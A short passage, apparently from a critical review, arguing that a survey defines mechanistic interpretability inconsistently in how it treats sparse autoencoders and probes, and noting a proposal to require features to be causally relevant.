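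More seriously, the survey does not apply its definition consistently. A later passage defines mechanistic interpretability as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, which is much closer to the broad technical sense and doesn't mention interventions. A table comparing methods lists sparse autoencoders as mechanistic but puts probes in a separate category that is "not mechanistic without causal intervention", even though training a sparse autoencoder doesn't involve intervening on the model either. Nanda's 2022 glossary had a similar inconsistency.

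Barez and colleagues partly resolve this by requiring a feature, by definition, to be causally relevant to the concept it represents. An entry in an autoencoder's dictionary would then count as a feature only after an intervention had confirmed its role. A direction found with a probe would also count if it passed the same test.
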